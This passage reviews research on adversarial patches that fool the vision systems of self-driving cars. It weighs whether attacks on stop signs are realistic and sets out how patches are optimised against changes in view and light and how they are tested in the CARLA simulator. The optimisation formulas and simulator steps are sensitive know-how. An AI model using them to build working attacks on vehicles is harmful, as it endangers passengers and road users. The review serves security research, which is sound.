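*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), from Google Brain and Princeton, raises a different objection, which applies even if every patch works. The paper mainly criticises work that defends models against tiny changes in the name of security without identifying an attacker who would be limited to tiny changes. Most of that criticism doesn't apply to patches, which can be as visible as the attacker likes, but the paper's stop sign example applies to them just as well.

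Gilmer and colleagues think that a rational attacker who wanted automated cars to crash at a junction, and could reach the stop sign, would put a bag over it, cover it with a picture of another sign or knock it down. The alternative is to spend days optimising an adversarial pattern that may not transfer to the cars that pass. Knocking the sign down takes no knowledge of machine learning, works against every detector and is unaffected by distance, angle or light. They reason similarly about a proposed adversarial licence plate, arguing that a driver who wants to avoid speeding fines would do better with fake mud or a spray that spoils the photograph.

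The second step of their argument is that the designers of a self-driving car have to make it safe when it misses a stop sign, whatever the cause. Signs blow over in storms, some junctions lack a sign they ought to have, and people wear T-shirts with road signs printed on them. No detector is perfect even on undamaged signs. Whether a sign is hidden by a patch or lying in a ditch, it is missing from the list of detected objects that the planner receives, so a car that copes with one case should cope with the other.

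Stealth is the obvious reason to use a patch instead of knocking down the sign. Gilmer and colleagues grant that a less noticeable attack may be easier to deny and may go undiscovered for longer, but they treat this as a bonus, not a requirement. For road signs the bonus could be large. A fallen stop sign endangers everyone at the junction, and a human driver can see that something is wrong. People can still read a sign with a few stickers on it, so only automated driving systems miss it. That would suit an attacker who wants to injure the passengers of one company's cars, or embarrass the company, and have the crash look like a software fault.

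How much stealth matters also depends on who is watching. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) assume that the attacker does not have to hide the patch from people, because nobody is driving the car. This makes the patch easier to use, but it also makes it easier to put a bag over the sign. Stealth gives the patch an advantage over the bag only where someone might notice and step in, such as a supervising driver, another motorist or a road crew.

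Another reply is that removing a sign cannot cause some errors. Eykholt and colleagues made stickers that caused YOLOv2 to detect stop signs where there were none, although they call those results preliminary. An attacker could more simply put up a real stop sign or a photograph of one, and Gilmer's printed T-shirts show how little effort that takes. But with the stickers, people see no stop sign and so have no explanation for why the car has stopped.

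The argument about simpler means is weakest for objects that the attacker needs to leave in place. Someone who wants a car to hit a parked truck cannot remove the truck, and there is no crude equivalent of knocking over a sign that would hide it from a camera. Steering attacks fall in between. An attacker could repaint the lane lines, but people would see the new lines, whereas the road patch that Sato and colleagues made looked like dirt and left the real ones legible. Gilmer and colleagues' argument is strongest for stop signs, which Wang and colleagues describe as the most widely studied target, so it weakens the case for much of the existing research but does not rule out the whole threat.

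Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed with its argument that a model with more ordinary errors should also be easier to attack. He replied that the number of errors matters less to security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them at will and expect other models to share them. A patch that works meets these conditions, unlike a random detector failure, but knocking over a sign meets them even better.

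### The record of misuse

All the evidence so far that patches can fool a detector comes from researchers' experiments. These experiments can't show whether anyone has put an optimised pattern on a public road to cause harm.

Gilmer and colleagues wanted security research to start from attacks that actually happen, and they found many outside driving, none of which required computing a model's gradients. Spammers disguise their text inside images. People who stream boxing matches illegally crop the picture or film a television screen to get past copyright filters. Users of Not Hotdog, a joke phone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog, fooled it with everyday objects and with a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. The stop-sign incident that the paper documents is a sign that had fallen over, shown in a photograph with the remark that this "attack" already occurs in the wild.

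The pattern supports the idea that people with a real motive use crude methods when those work. But the examples are from 2018, when there were fewer automated cars to attack, and spam and piracy make money in a way that causing a crash does not.

Records of misuse on the road would be hard to interpret. An investigator who finds stickers on a sign cannot tell by looking whether they are vandalism or an optimised pattern. Finding out would require testing them on the software of the car involved, since a car that misses a sign behaves the same way whatever the cause. A lack of known attacks would therefore be weak evidence that none had happened, and even weaker evidence that none will happen in future.

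### The complaint that studies measured the wrong thing

Wang and colleagues hold the third view. They object that earlier researchers cited the risk of crashes and broken traffic rules to justify studying hiding attacks, but then counted the frames in which a detector missed an object. None of the five attacks in their simulated drives led to a violation. They say this is because the tracker had always picked up the sign before the car reached its minimum braking distance.

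That distance was about 15 metres at 30 miles per hour. Eykholt and colleagues had tested their signs only up to 30 feet (roughly 9 metres), and a car at that speed should already be braking when it is that close. Hiding the sign only within that range may achieve nothing if the tracker has already registered it.

Success rates based on frame counts can also overstate an attack's effect. Wang and colleagues repeated Eykholt's sticker attack against YOLOv2, and it succeeded in 61% of frames in the original set-up, close to the published 63.5%. When they filmed from the driving lane with the sign at the roadside, where stop signs normally stand, YOLOv2 detected the altered sign in 90% of frames between 5 and 10 metres away. They report a success rate of 71.2% over the whole approach, from 45 metres to 4. But that figure is 100% minus the average of the detection rates in nine distance bands,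 and YOLOv2 detected almost nothing beyond 20 metres, with or without stickers. The same calculation gives 66.4% for an ordinary stop sign, so most of the reported success came from YOLOv2's limited range.

Wong and colleagues also object that studies using whole vehicles often relied on a purpose-built car and a private course, so other laboratories could not repeat them or tell whether the results applied to a different system. They instead attacked three publicly available driving programs in CARLA without changing the programs' code. Some attacks misled the network but failed to move the car as intended, because a controller or a rule based on satellite positioning overrode the network's output.

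Neither group concludes that cars are safe. Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks to account for the car's braking and tracking, and violations rose by around 70%. Wong and colleagues found that patches designed to stop a car often worked across different driving programs, while patches designed to steer it needed more tailoring to each program.

The complaint applies to the reassuring studies as well. Lu and colleagues drove a real car towards a real sign, but the detector was not controlling the car. The claim that a controller would have stopped correctly was an inference from the frames, just as the opposite claim was an inference in the alarming papers.

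### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to six questions that evidence can address:

- Can one printed pattern keep working as distance, angle and light change, without becoming so conspicuous that someone removes it? Lu and colleagues doubted this in 2017, and the replies show that it is possible at least at short range.
- Which tests deserve belief, given that the same stickers hid a sign in 61% of frames in one set-up and 10% in part of another?
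- How often does a wrong detection lead to a wrong manoeuvre, once the tracker, the planner and the controller have all had their say?
- Does a pattern made on a public model work on a car whose software the attacker has never seen? Without this, the claim that one patch threatens every passing car shrinks to those that run a known model.
- Are end-to-end and vision-language drivers easier or harder to mislead than the detectors in most of these experiments?
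- Can defences remove the danger at an acceptable cost, against an attacker who knows about them?

Gilmer's objection would still hold if all six questions had favourable answers, because it is about what an attacker would choose, not what a patch can do. It is weaker, though, wherever a patch gives the attacker something that a bag over the sign does not.

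## Whether one printed pattern survives distance, angle and light

A pattern passes through a printer, daylight, a lens, a sensor and image-processing software before it reaches the model. Each removes some of the detail that the attacker optimised, and the loss changes as the car approaches. Attackers can plan for these losses. This often works at short range, but is much less certain to work at the distances where a car first needs to detect a sign.

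### What each step destroys

Printers can't reproduce every colour a screen can show, and they get others slightly wrong, as Eykholt and colleagues illustrate with a print next to the digital original. Two shades may come out almost the same even if the difference between them affects the model's output. Outdoors, a glossy print reflects the sky from some angles, so glare covers part of the pattern, and creases in the paper distort its shape. Shade lowers the contrast, and evening sun tints the colours.

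A flat pattern looks narrower from the side, and at 60 degrees off centre it appears half as wide as it does head-on. The lens and the car's movement both blur fine edges. The sensor then records one colour for each pixel, averaged over everything the pixel covers, and adds some random noise. The software usually then shrinks the frame to the size the model accepts, which averages neighbouring pixels together.

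Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* that shrinking an image weakens the attack in the same way as moving the camera further away. Both mix neighbouring colours and erase fine patterns.

### Fifteen pixels at 50 metres

The earlier formula for an object's width in the image, focal length × width / distance, is called the pinhole rule. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a stop sign 0.75 metres wide spans 15 pixels at 50 metres and 75 pixels at 10 metres. Each pixel covers 5 centimetres of the sign at 50 metres and 1 centimetre at 10 metres. If the pattern has black and white stripes 2.5 centimetres wide, each stripe spans two and a half pixels at 10 metres and is easy to make out. At 50 metres, a black stripe and a white one fit into a single pixel, which records grey. If the software also shrinks the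 frame to a third of its width, the sign is 5 pixels wide at 50 metres.

The attacker could use larger blocks instead. Blocks 15 centimetres wide would still span 3 pixels at 50 metres, but only about 25 would fit on the sign, leaving few choices to optimise. Bagley and colleagues measured a similar trade-off with patches made of irregular areas of uniform colour. The attack was ineffective with fewer than about 1,000 areas, and using many more than 1,000 did not improve it further.

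A stop sign's octagonal shape, red colour and perhaps its lettering remain visible at a distance, and these features identify it. Eykholt and colleagues found that their attack failed when distance, poor light or a sharp angle left only those features visible. But detectors also struggle with small, unaltered signs. Lu and colleagues reported that both detectors they tried became less accurate as the sign looked smaller, and that YOLO failed well before Faster R-CNN. The pattern on a sign may therefore not be the reason a detector misses it at 50 metres. An attack that works only in the last few metres may also come too late, since the car should already be braking by then.

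### Optimising for the average view

The standard way to make a pattern tolerate these losses is expectation over transformation. Athalye and Sutskever introduced it for flat images in 2017, and Athalye and three new co-authors extended it to solid objects later that year. For a patch, the attacker looks for

p* = arg min_p E_{v∼V} [ L( f( r_v(x, p) ), t ) ]

Here p is the pattern, x is a background photograph and v is one set of viewing conditions from the range V that the attacker expects. The function r_v simulates the picture a camera would take of p under those conditions, and it replaces R, the real path from the street to the finished image. The model f, the goal t and the loss L are the same as in the earlier patch formula. E is the average over the conditions in V.

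The program can't try every condition, so at each step it samples a batch of them. For each one, it picks a distance, an angle and a position in the frame, then warps the patch by perspective, so that when a square is seen from the side, its nearer edge looks longer than its farther one. Every pixel of the warped patch is a weighted sum of pixels in the original, which lets the program trace the effect of each original pixel on the loss. Next it varies the light by replacing each colour value c with a × c + b, where a is a random change in brightness or contrast and b is a random offset, and adds noise. The model processes the whole batch, and the program adjusts p to lower the average loss.

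Averaging the loss over camera positions removes detail that helps from only one of them. Suppose darkening a spot lowers the loss by 4 when the camera is 10 metres away and raises it by 4 at 30 metres. The two effects cancel, so the spot stays as it is, while a change that lowers the loss at both distances is kept.

To test this on solid objects, Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with a surface optimised to make a classifier label it "rifle". In 100 photographs from different viewpoints, the classifier labelled it "rifle" in 82, gave another wrong label in 16 and classified it correctly as a turtle in 2. A baseball optimised to be classified as an espresso was labelled that way in 59 of 100 photographs. The printer's colours were noticeably inaccurate, but the researchers had included random colour errors in the optimisation.

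The choice of V limits what these results imply for driving. The turtle could face any direction and the simulated light varied from half to double strength, but the simulated camera distance varied only from 2.5 to 3 units. A car's distance from an object shrinks fivefold as it approaches from 50 metres to 10. Athalye and colleagues say that the method guarantees nothing outside the sampled conditions and that a wider range generally requires a larger change to the object. The target may also vary. *Fool the Stoplight*, a 2025 paper on attacking traffic-light detectors, notes that a traffic light's appearance depends on which lamp is lit.

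### Printable colours and smooth patterns

Attackers often add two penalties to the average loss. The non-printability score keeps the pattern to colours that the printer can produce:

NPS = Σ_c Π_k |c − k|

The sum covers every colour c in the pattern, and the product covers every colour k on a list of printable ones. If c matches a printable colour exactly, one factor is zero, so the penalty for c is zero. As a simplified example with shades of grey from 0 to 1, suppose a printer can produce only 0 and 0.8. A shade of 0.9 then has a penalty of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, while 0.8 has a penalty of zero.

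The smoothness penalty, called total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

TV = Σ_{i,j} ( |p_{i+1,j} − p_{i,j}| + |p_{i,j+1} − p_{i,j}| )

When Eykholt and colleagues first attacked a detector, their patterns came out heavily pixelated and became less effective with distance. They increased the range by replacing their earlier penalty with total variation, which adds up the differences between neighboring pixels. A row of pixels that alternates 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 5. The row 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 has the same amount of black and white but a total variation of 1, and its two solid blocks are more likely to survive blurring.

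More recent evidence suggests that most of the benefit comes from averaging over views. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) placed patches in three-dimensional reconstructions of real scenes and varied how each patch was made. Expectation over transformation widened the range of views from which a patch worked, while the two penalties mainly made it more printable or smoother. But the comparison used rendered images rather than printed patches, so it could hardly have shown a benefit from printable colours.

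### The stop-sign stickers

Eykholt and colleagues combined most of these ideas in their 2018 attack on a real stop sign. They optimised over real photographs of signs at different distances, angles and light levels, as well as over artificial crops and brightness changes, because they thought simulated transformations alone might miss some physical effects. Their formula included a printability term and a penalty on the size of the change. A mask confined the change to the sign and, in the sticker attacks, to shapes that resembled graffiti or abstract art.

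The researchers built two classifiers. One recognised 17 common American signs with 91% accuracy on test images. The other was trained on German signs, with American stop signs replacing the German stop signs, and was 95.7% accurate. The attack aimed to make the first classify the stop sign as "Speed Limit 45" and the second as "Speed Limit 80".

The stationary test used 15 camera positions between 5 and 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) from the sign. The angles went up to 60 degrees at 5 feet, but beyond 20 feet every photograph was head-on. For the drive-by test, the researchers mounted a phone on a car and started filming about 250 feet (76 metres) away. They drove straight towards the sign at up to 20 miles per hour and classified every tenth frame. Both classifiers had to give the attacker's chosen label for a trial to count as a success. A trial counted only if the classifier read an ordinary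 sign correctly under the same conditions.

| Pattern | Classifier | Success, stationary positions | Success, drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster resembling a faded stop sign | American signs | 100% | 100% |
| Graffiti stickers | American signs | 66.7% | – |
| Black and white abstract stickers | American signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white abstract stickers | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

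Some attacks succeeded by only a small margin. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, the first classifier assigned a probability of 37% to "Speed Limit 45" and 31% to "Stop". The researchers did not control the light, which ranged from indoor lighting to daylight.

These results show that simple stickers can withstand a change of viewpoint. They are weaker evidence about distance, because the researchers cropped each photograph by hand and resized it to fit the network's input, which removed most of the effect of distance. A sign 12 metres away filled the input just as a nearby one did. By the pinhole rule, with a 1,000-pixel focal length, their 76-centimetre sign would span 62 pixels at that distance, while the classifier's input was only 32 pixels wide. Every stationary photograph therefore probably held more detail than the network could use.

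With random crops instead, which kept most of the sign in view, the abstract stickers produced the chosen label about 70% of the time on the first classifier and 60% on the second. A classifier also has to assign one of its labels to every input, so it cannot output that there is no sign.

### Why detectors are harder

A detector scores many boxes across the whole scene, and it misses a stop sign only if the sign's score falls below the threshold in every box. The version of YOLOv2 that Eykholt and colleagues attacked has 19 × 19 cells with five boxes each, or 1,805 boxes in all. The researchers therefore minimised the highest stop-sign score among all the boxes.

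As the car moves, the sign changes size and passes from one cell of the detector's grid to another. The researchers' first patterns failed as soon as the sign moved within the image, so they moved and rotated the sign at random during optimisation. The resulting poster hid or disguised the sign in 85.6% of video frames indoors, compared with 72.5% outdoors. The stickers did about as well indoors, at 85%, but often failed when part of the sign left the frame, because part of the pattern was then out of view.

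In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) adapted expectation over transformation to Faster R-CNN. One sign may fall inside many of the overlapping regions this detector proposes, so they averaged the loss over all the regions as well as over the simulated views. They changed only the red part of the sign, leaving the white lettering intact so that people could still read the sign.

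The researchers printed three strong patterns and photographed them from the same 15 positions as the stop-sign stickers. The pattern designed to be detected as a person succeeded from 13 positions and the one designed to be detected as a sports ball from 6, but each stopped the detector from giving "stop sign" as its top answer from 14. A third pattern, with no particular target, did so from 11. All three failed at 60 degrees, which the researchers attribute to leaving slanted views out of the optimisation. Less conspicuous versions of the three prevented a correct top answer from only 2, 8 and 8 positions respectively.

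For the drive-by tests, the researchers put each strong pattern next to a real stop sign in a car park and drove towards the pair from about 200 feet (61 metres) away at 5 to 15 miles per hour. Faster R-CNN detected the real sign in every frame. It detected the person pattern as a stop sign in 1 of 405 frames, and did not detect either of the other two patterns as a stop sign in any of their 445 and 367 frames.

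This is strong evidence that distance alone does not protect a detector, since the real sign beside each pattern shows that the detector could recognise signs at that range. But the test conditions were close to the best case for an attacker. The researchers had the model's weights, accepted conspicuous patterns and drove slowly. They filmed in 4K, which gives a distant sign three times as many pixels across as a 1,280-pixel-wide frame with the same field of view. Most of the other detectors they tried still recognised the signs.

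Indoor and outdoor results also differ, and not always in the same direction. Chen and colleagues' untargeted pattern failed at 25 and 40 feet indoors but never failed during the drive, while Eykholt and colleagues' patterns did worse outdoors. Success in one setting is therefore a poor predictor of success in another, even for the same print and detector.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Yuan and Zhang made the most detailed recent comparison. They attached printed patches to seven objects, including three road signs, a laptop and a book, and took about 305 photographs of each scene. For each photograph, they also simulated the patch with the usual shortcut of warping it and pasting it into an image from the same viewpoint. The table shows how often a transformer classifier gave the attacker's chosen label.

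| Distance | Angle | Printed patch | Pasted patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2% | 57.7% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2% | 59.9% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.7% | 44.5% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0% | 47.2% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.9% | 55.6% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.2% | 8.3% |

At close range and a steep angle, pasted patches succeeded 60% of the time, but printed ones almost never worked. Beyond 3 metres, tests with pasted patches instead underestimated how often printed ones succeeded. These errors partly cancel, so the overall success rates of 45.3% for printed patches and 51.7% for pasted ones are misleadingly close. Printed patches had a high success rate at steep angles between 1 and 3 metres, despite almost always failing closer in, which suggests that angle matters less than which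 object and view happen to fall in each group.

Success beyond 3 metres was less than half the head-on rate closer in. Other recent tests mostly show the same decline:

- *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) photographed 30 kinds of patch at 3, 6 and 9 metres. The detector's average precision rose from 60% at the closest range to 85% at 9 metres, so the patches did less harm further away.
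- *The Outline of Deception* (2025) put patterns along the edges of signs. They fooled a sign classifier in close to 80% of white-box trials, with little variation by angle but a decline with distance. The signs were A4 prints, about 0.21 metres wide, so by the pinhole rule a print at 2 metres looks as large as a full-size sign at about 7.
- *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) tested a 24-centimetre patch worn by a person, with 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle. It worked best at 1 to 1.5 metres.
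- *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) fixed two printed bars to a real speed-limit sign and photographed it from four distances, the longest 4.58 metres. Four newer classifiers, two of them transformers, misread it in 10 of 16 cases. Newer architectures are evidently no cure, but four photographs are too few to estimate a rate.

Bagley and colleagues tested a longer range, 2 to 9 metres, using cardboard figures with patches on a screen. The effect generally weakened with distance but sometimes jumped back up, and some patches still worked at 45 degrees to the side. They call the performance erratic and suspect that lighting and losses in the camera are responsible. Because they used a screen, which produces its own light, their tests leave out the effects of printing and most of the effects of sunlight.

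In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a person held a patch printed on A4 paper while a car approached from 20 metres. The YOLOv4-tiny detector stopped detecting the person for more than two seconds, from 4 metres away until the car reached them. The failure lasted this long because the car was moving slowly, at an average of less than 4.5 miles per hour. At 30 miles per hour, it would cover the same distance in 0.3 seconds.

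Light has received less attention than distance. The defence study used five levels of brightness. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) filmed patched cars from the air in sun and shade, and scored the attack using the detector's confidence, with lower scores meaning a stronger attack. In a car park, the scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.75. Both the vehicle and the light changed between those two results, so they do not isolate the effect of the sun.

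Researchers have mostly not varied the weather on purpose in driving tests. Chen and colleagues filmed in whatever weather they had, and the researchers in the A4 test tried to keep it constant. Fog would lower a pattern's contrast and raindrops on the lens would blur it, but both would also make an ordinary sign harder to detect, so bad weather could help or hurt an attacker.

Several of these studies also used old detectors. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested a wider range, from YOLOv3 to YOLOv11 and the transformer-based DETR, on altered signs filmed at different distances, angles and light levels. The attack using its speed-limit sign succeeded 84% of the time against Faster R-CNN, a design from 2015.

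### What would settle it

A convincing test would use full-size signs in their normal place at the roadside. Researchers would film from the point where a current detector first finds an ordinary sign until the car passes the sign, using the same printed pattern throughout. They would repeat the drive in sun, shade, dusk, rain and fog, with more than one camera, and report the results separately for each distance.

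Researchers would also need to test an unaltered sign under every condition for comparison. Yuan and Zhang define attack gain as the failure rate with the patch minus the failure rate without it. If a detector misses an altered sign in 70% of frames at 40 metres and an ordinary one in 60%, the patch accounts for only 10 percentage points.

Researchers should measure sample size in drives as well as frames, because neighbouring frames in one video are nearly identical. Even if a patch never hid the sign for long enough in any of 20 drives, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

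An attack gain that stayed large from 50 metres down to 15, in most kinds of light, would show that one printed pattern can hide a sign over the part of the approach where the car must react. If the gain disappeared beyond about 10 metres, Lu and colleagues' original doubt would be largely right in practice, though they were wrong that changes in distance and angle defeat every printed pattern.

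## What placing a patch in a simulator requires

In a simulator, researchers can repeat a drive with the same road, traffic and sunlight, and change only the pattern on the patch. To put the pattern into the scene rather than onto the finished image, a tester edits an asset, a simulated object made of a shape, surface images called textures, and a material that sets how the surface responds to light. The steps below are for CARLA, the simulator that Wong and colleagues used. CARLA runs on Unreal Engine, a commercial game engine from Epic Games, and most of the practical difficulty comes from the engine.

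### Choosing a surface and finding its texture

The patch has to be on a surface that an attacker could reach, and its pattern has to look large enough to the camera. Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Deception*, tested size separately from the pattern. They disguised a patch as a red camellia and optimised it so that a detector would report a stop sign. When they replaced the usual texture of CARLA's stop sign with the patch, the car stopped much as it does for the ordinary sign. The patch failed on a simulated pedestrian's T-shirt, but it worked once they enlarged the pedestrian until the flower was as big as a stop sign. Without the test on the sign, they could not have told whether the patch failed on the T-shirt because the pattern was weak or because it was small.

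The object also needs a texture of its own. Game engines save memory by using one image on many objects and by repeating a small image across a large surface. If a wall repeats a two-metre picture of bricks, a patch painted into that picture appears every two metres. Roads are even harder to edit. CARLA's *Material customization* describes painting a road by blending several textures through masks, so there is no single picture of one stretch of road to edit. A tester can instead lay a thin panel on the road or add a decal, an image that the engine projects onto the surface below it.

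A script has to refer to the object by its exact name. In an example from CARLA's *Change textures through the API*, an apartment block's internal name has an extra "_2" at the end that the name listed in the editor lacks, and the user sees the internal name only by hovering over the entry. A script can also retrieve every object name from the running simulator and keep those that contain a word such as "Apartment". The tester then exports the object's texture from the editor and changes it in ordinary image software.

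### From a flat image to a finished surface

Modellers give each corner of the shape two texture coordinates, u and v, so that the renderer, the part of the engine that draws the image, can put each part of the texture in the right place. u runs from 0 to 1 across the texture, and v runs from 0 to 1 up it. On a flat board whose corners have the coordinates (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), a point 60% of the way across and 20% of the way up takes its colour from u = 0.6, v = 0.2. If the pattern has 16 × 16 cells, this point falls in the tenth column and the fourth row from the bottom.

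A road sign's face may fill only one corner of its texture, with the back and the pole elsewhere. Exporting the original texture shows this layout. Curved surfaces stretch some parts of a pattern and squeeze others. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* used planar projection, which casts the pattern onto the surface in straight lines and is accurate only where the surface is flat. The researchers placed patches on the sides and backs of trucks this way and ran a detector on views from several positions. They show example images from CARLA but give no success rate for the simulator, and the detector was not driving the car.

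The texture's colours are only part of what the camera sees. CARLA's *MaterialParameter.h* (2021), a file in the simulator's code, lists four kinds of image that a script can replace:

- The diffuse image holds the surface's basic colours.
- The normal image tilts the surface slightly from point to point, so that a flat shape looks bumpy under a light.
- A combined image holds values such as roughness and metallic shine.
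- The emissive image holds light that the surface gives off by itself.

For a matt print, the tester replaces the diffuse image and checks that the other three images don't leave the old object's dents or gloss on the new pattern. The shading model, the rule for combining these images with the light in the scene, isn't on the list, and the tester can change it only in the editor.

The tester can build the new texture into the map or send it to a simulation that is already running. CARLA (2021) added the second method in version 0.9.13 and named adversarial attacks as one use for it. A script copies the colour of each pixel into a texture object, then makes one call with the name of the target, the kind of image and the new texture. This lets a tester compare many patterns without rebuilding the map.

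CARLA's announcement suggests updating textures continuously to challenge a network. That could represent an electronic billboard, but a test of a printed patch has to keep the pattern fixed for the whole drive.

### Checking the patch before the drive

A mistake in placing the patch can look like a failed attack. CARLA's sample code from 2021 reverses the order of the rows when it copies an image, but its tutorial on changing textures keeps the original order, so one of the two will apply the pattern upside down on any given object. A test card with a different letter in each corner shows which one.

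The same card can carry squares of known colour, which show how much the simulated light changes those colours. It can also confirm the scale. By the pinhole rule, a board 2 metres wide should span 100 pixels at 20 metres if the focal length is 1,000 pixels.

The tester has to view the patch through every camera the driving program uses, at the resolution the model receives. Wong and colleagues note that their three driving programs had different numbers of cameras and different resolutions, so one standard patch was unlikely to work on all of them. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues copied the camera settings of the dataset associated with their target, including field of view, motion blur, shutter speed and aperture. A patch optimised on sharper images than the target receives might depend on detail missing from the target's input.

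The tester then reruns the route with the original surface, with a control such as random noise, and with the patch, keeping the starting point, traffic and weather the same. If the car stops for both the noise and the patch, the result is not evidence that optimising the patch worked.

### What each kind of edit costs

A developer can place a patch by replacing an object's texture, which changes its surface but keeps its shape, or by projecting a decal, which has no shape of its own, onto a surface. CARLA's *Add a new map* suggests decals for cracks and manholes. They suit a patch on the road because they follow the road's slope, but they can also land on a car that enters the projected area unless the developer excludes vehicles.

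Adding a new object takes the most work. CARLA's *Content authoring* gives the example of a police barrier downloaded from a website. The model was 5 metres tall, so the developers scaled it down to 1 metre. Without this step, a patch covering the barrier would have had 25 times its realistic area. They also moved the model's anchor point to the ground, exported it as an FBX file (a common format for 3D models), and dragged it into the Unreal editor. They then added its name and location to a configuration file so that a script could place it in the street.

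An older method, described in CARLA's *Add new props*, also requires a label such as "TrafficSign". If the tester misspells the label, the simulator treats the object as unlabelled, which could distort a test that scores a detector against the simulator's labels.

| | Replace a texture | Add a decal | Import an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine work | A script, if the texture's layout is known | Editing the map | Preparing, importing and registering a model |
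| Permissions | None from Epic for the script alone | Access to Unreal's source code | The same, plus a licence for any downloaded model |
| Version lock-in | Needs CARLA 0.9.13 or later | Tied to the map and the engine version | The model file is portable, the packaged asset usually isn't |

To use the editor, a tester has to build CARLA from source. For the version on Unreal 4.26, CARLA's *Linux build* estimates that this takes at least four hours and 130 GB of disk space. The build uses CARLA's modified copy of the engine. Access to the engine's source requires an Epic account linked to an account on GitHub, which hosts the code, according to Epic Games' *Downloading source code in Unreal Engine*. The newer version on Unreal 5.5 needs 225 GB of disk space and up to three hours for the first build of the engine, according to CARLA.

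Someone who has only the packaged version of CARLA can import an object through Docker, which runs software in a closed environment, but creating that environment takes four hours and 400 GB. It's easier to reuse a shape from CARLA's library, since a script can place it in the street even in the packaged version.

This work is done once, but the engine keeps changing. CARLA moved to Unreal 4.24 in April 2020 (CARLA, 2020) and to a modified 4.26 in August 2021 (CARLA, 2021). A version on Unreal 5.5, with more realistic light and reflections, followed in December 2024. According to its release note, MattRoweEAIF's *CARLA 0.10.0 Release with Unreal Engine 5.5!* (2024), at release Towns 1 to 9 were missing, the weather was fixed at daylight, the usual import process did not work, and a script could change textures only on objects with a blueprint, a template from which the simulator creates them.

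Wong and colleagues ran their experiments in Town 2. A laboratory that wanted to repeat them with the better lighting of that release would have had to rebuild the town, and still couldn't have changed the sun's position. The older line of releases has continued in parallel, and MattRoweEAIF's *CARLA 0.9.16 Release* (2025) added support for scenes reconstructed from real sensor data.

### Why the renderer gets in the way

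Placing a finished patch is a matter of patience. Optimising one in the simulator is harder, because the attacker needs the slope of the loss for every number in the pattern. By the chain rule, that slope is

∂L/∂pⱼ = Σᵢ (∂L/∂xᵢ) × (∂xᵢ/∂pⱼ)

Here pⱼ is one number in the pattern, xᵢ is one number in the camera image and L is the attacker's loss. The first factor comes from a backward pass through the network, as before. The second is how much the image changes when the pattern changes, and it could come only from the renderer.

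Suppose the value x of one image pixel blends 70% of pattern cell A with 30% of cell B, and the lighting halves the result, so that x = 0.5 × (0.7A + 0.3B). If raising x by one unit raises the loss by 2, then raising A by one unit raises the loss by 2 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.7, and raising B by one unit raises it by 2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.3. The calculation is simple if the constants 0.5, 0.7 and 0.3 are known, but an ordinary game engine returns only the finished image, because games don't need the constants.

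An attacker could estimate the slopes by changing one number at a time and rendering again. A colour pattern of 16 × 16 cells has 768 numbers, so one estimate takes 769 images for each view. An attack with 100 views and 500 steps would need more than 38 million images. Rendering them would take 18 days at 25 frames a second, which is about the peak rate in the CARLA team's tests of version 0.10.0. A pattern of 300 × 300 pixels would take about 17 years.

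### Getting a gradient, or doing without one

For a flat patch, a formula can replace the renderer. Wong and colleagues computed where the patch's four corners lie relative to each camera, projected them into the image, and warped the pattern to fit between them. They did this in PyTorch, a machine-learning library that records each operation so that it can compute gradients back through the warp. They optimised the pattern on frames recorded in CARLA, using this formula to add the patch. For the final drive, they put the patch in the scene and CARLA rendered it.

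The more closely the formula matches the simulator, the better it works. Perspective is easy to get right because the tester knows the camera's exact position and focal length. Light is harder to match, and when a passing car hides part of the patch, the tester needs a separate mask.

Studies of vehicle camouflage, which cover a whole car with an adversarial pattern, need a more general method because a car body is curved. One option is a differentiable renderer, a program that draws three-dimensional shapes and computes how each image pixel depends on the texture. Donghua Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) used one in *FCA* to optimise a pattern over a car's entire surface, and blended the rendered car into pictures of a realistic scene. Such renderers usually model light, shadows and reflections more simply than a game engine does, so a pattern may work in the renderer used to optimise it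 but fail in the one used to test it.

An attacker can also train a neural network to imitate the realistic renderer. *DTA* (Suryanto, Kim and colleagues, 2022) trains a network to predict how a rendered car changes when its texture changes, while the shape and lighting stay the same. The attacker can compute gradients through this network and then test the resulting texture in CARLA. *CAMOU* (Zhang, Foroosh and colleagues, 2019) trains a network to imitate the simulator and the detector together, so it needs gradients from neither.

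The optimiser may exploit mistakes in any imitation. If the network wrongly predicts that a certain shade of green makes the car disappear, the optimiser fills the pattern with that green. The researchers then have to render the pattern properly, use the new pictures to correct the imitation, and optimise again.

Search without gradients treats the simulator and the driving program as a single black box, so the attacker doesn't need to differentiate through either. The attacker tries a pattern, runs the drive, scores what the car did and uses the scores to choose the next pattern. The renderer can be as realistic as the attacker likes, and the score includes the effects of the car's controllers. But each trial requires a simulated drive, so the search is practical only for patterns described by a few numbers.

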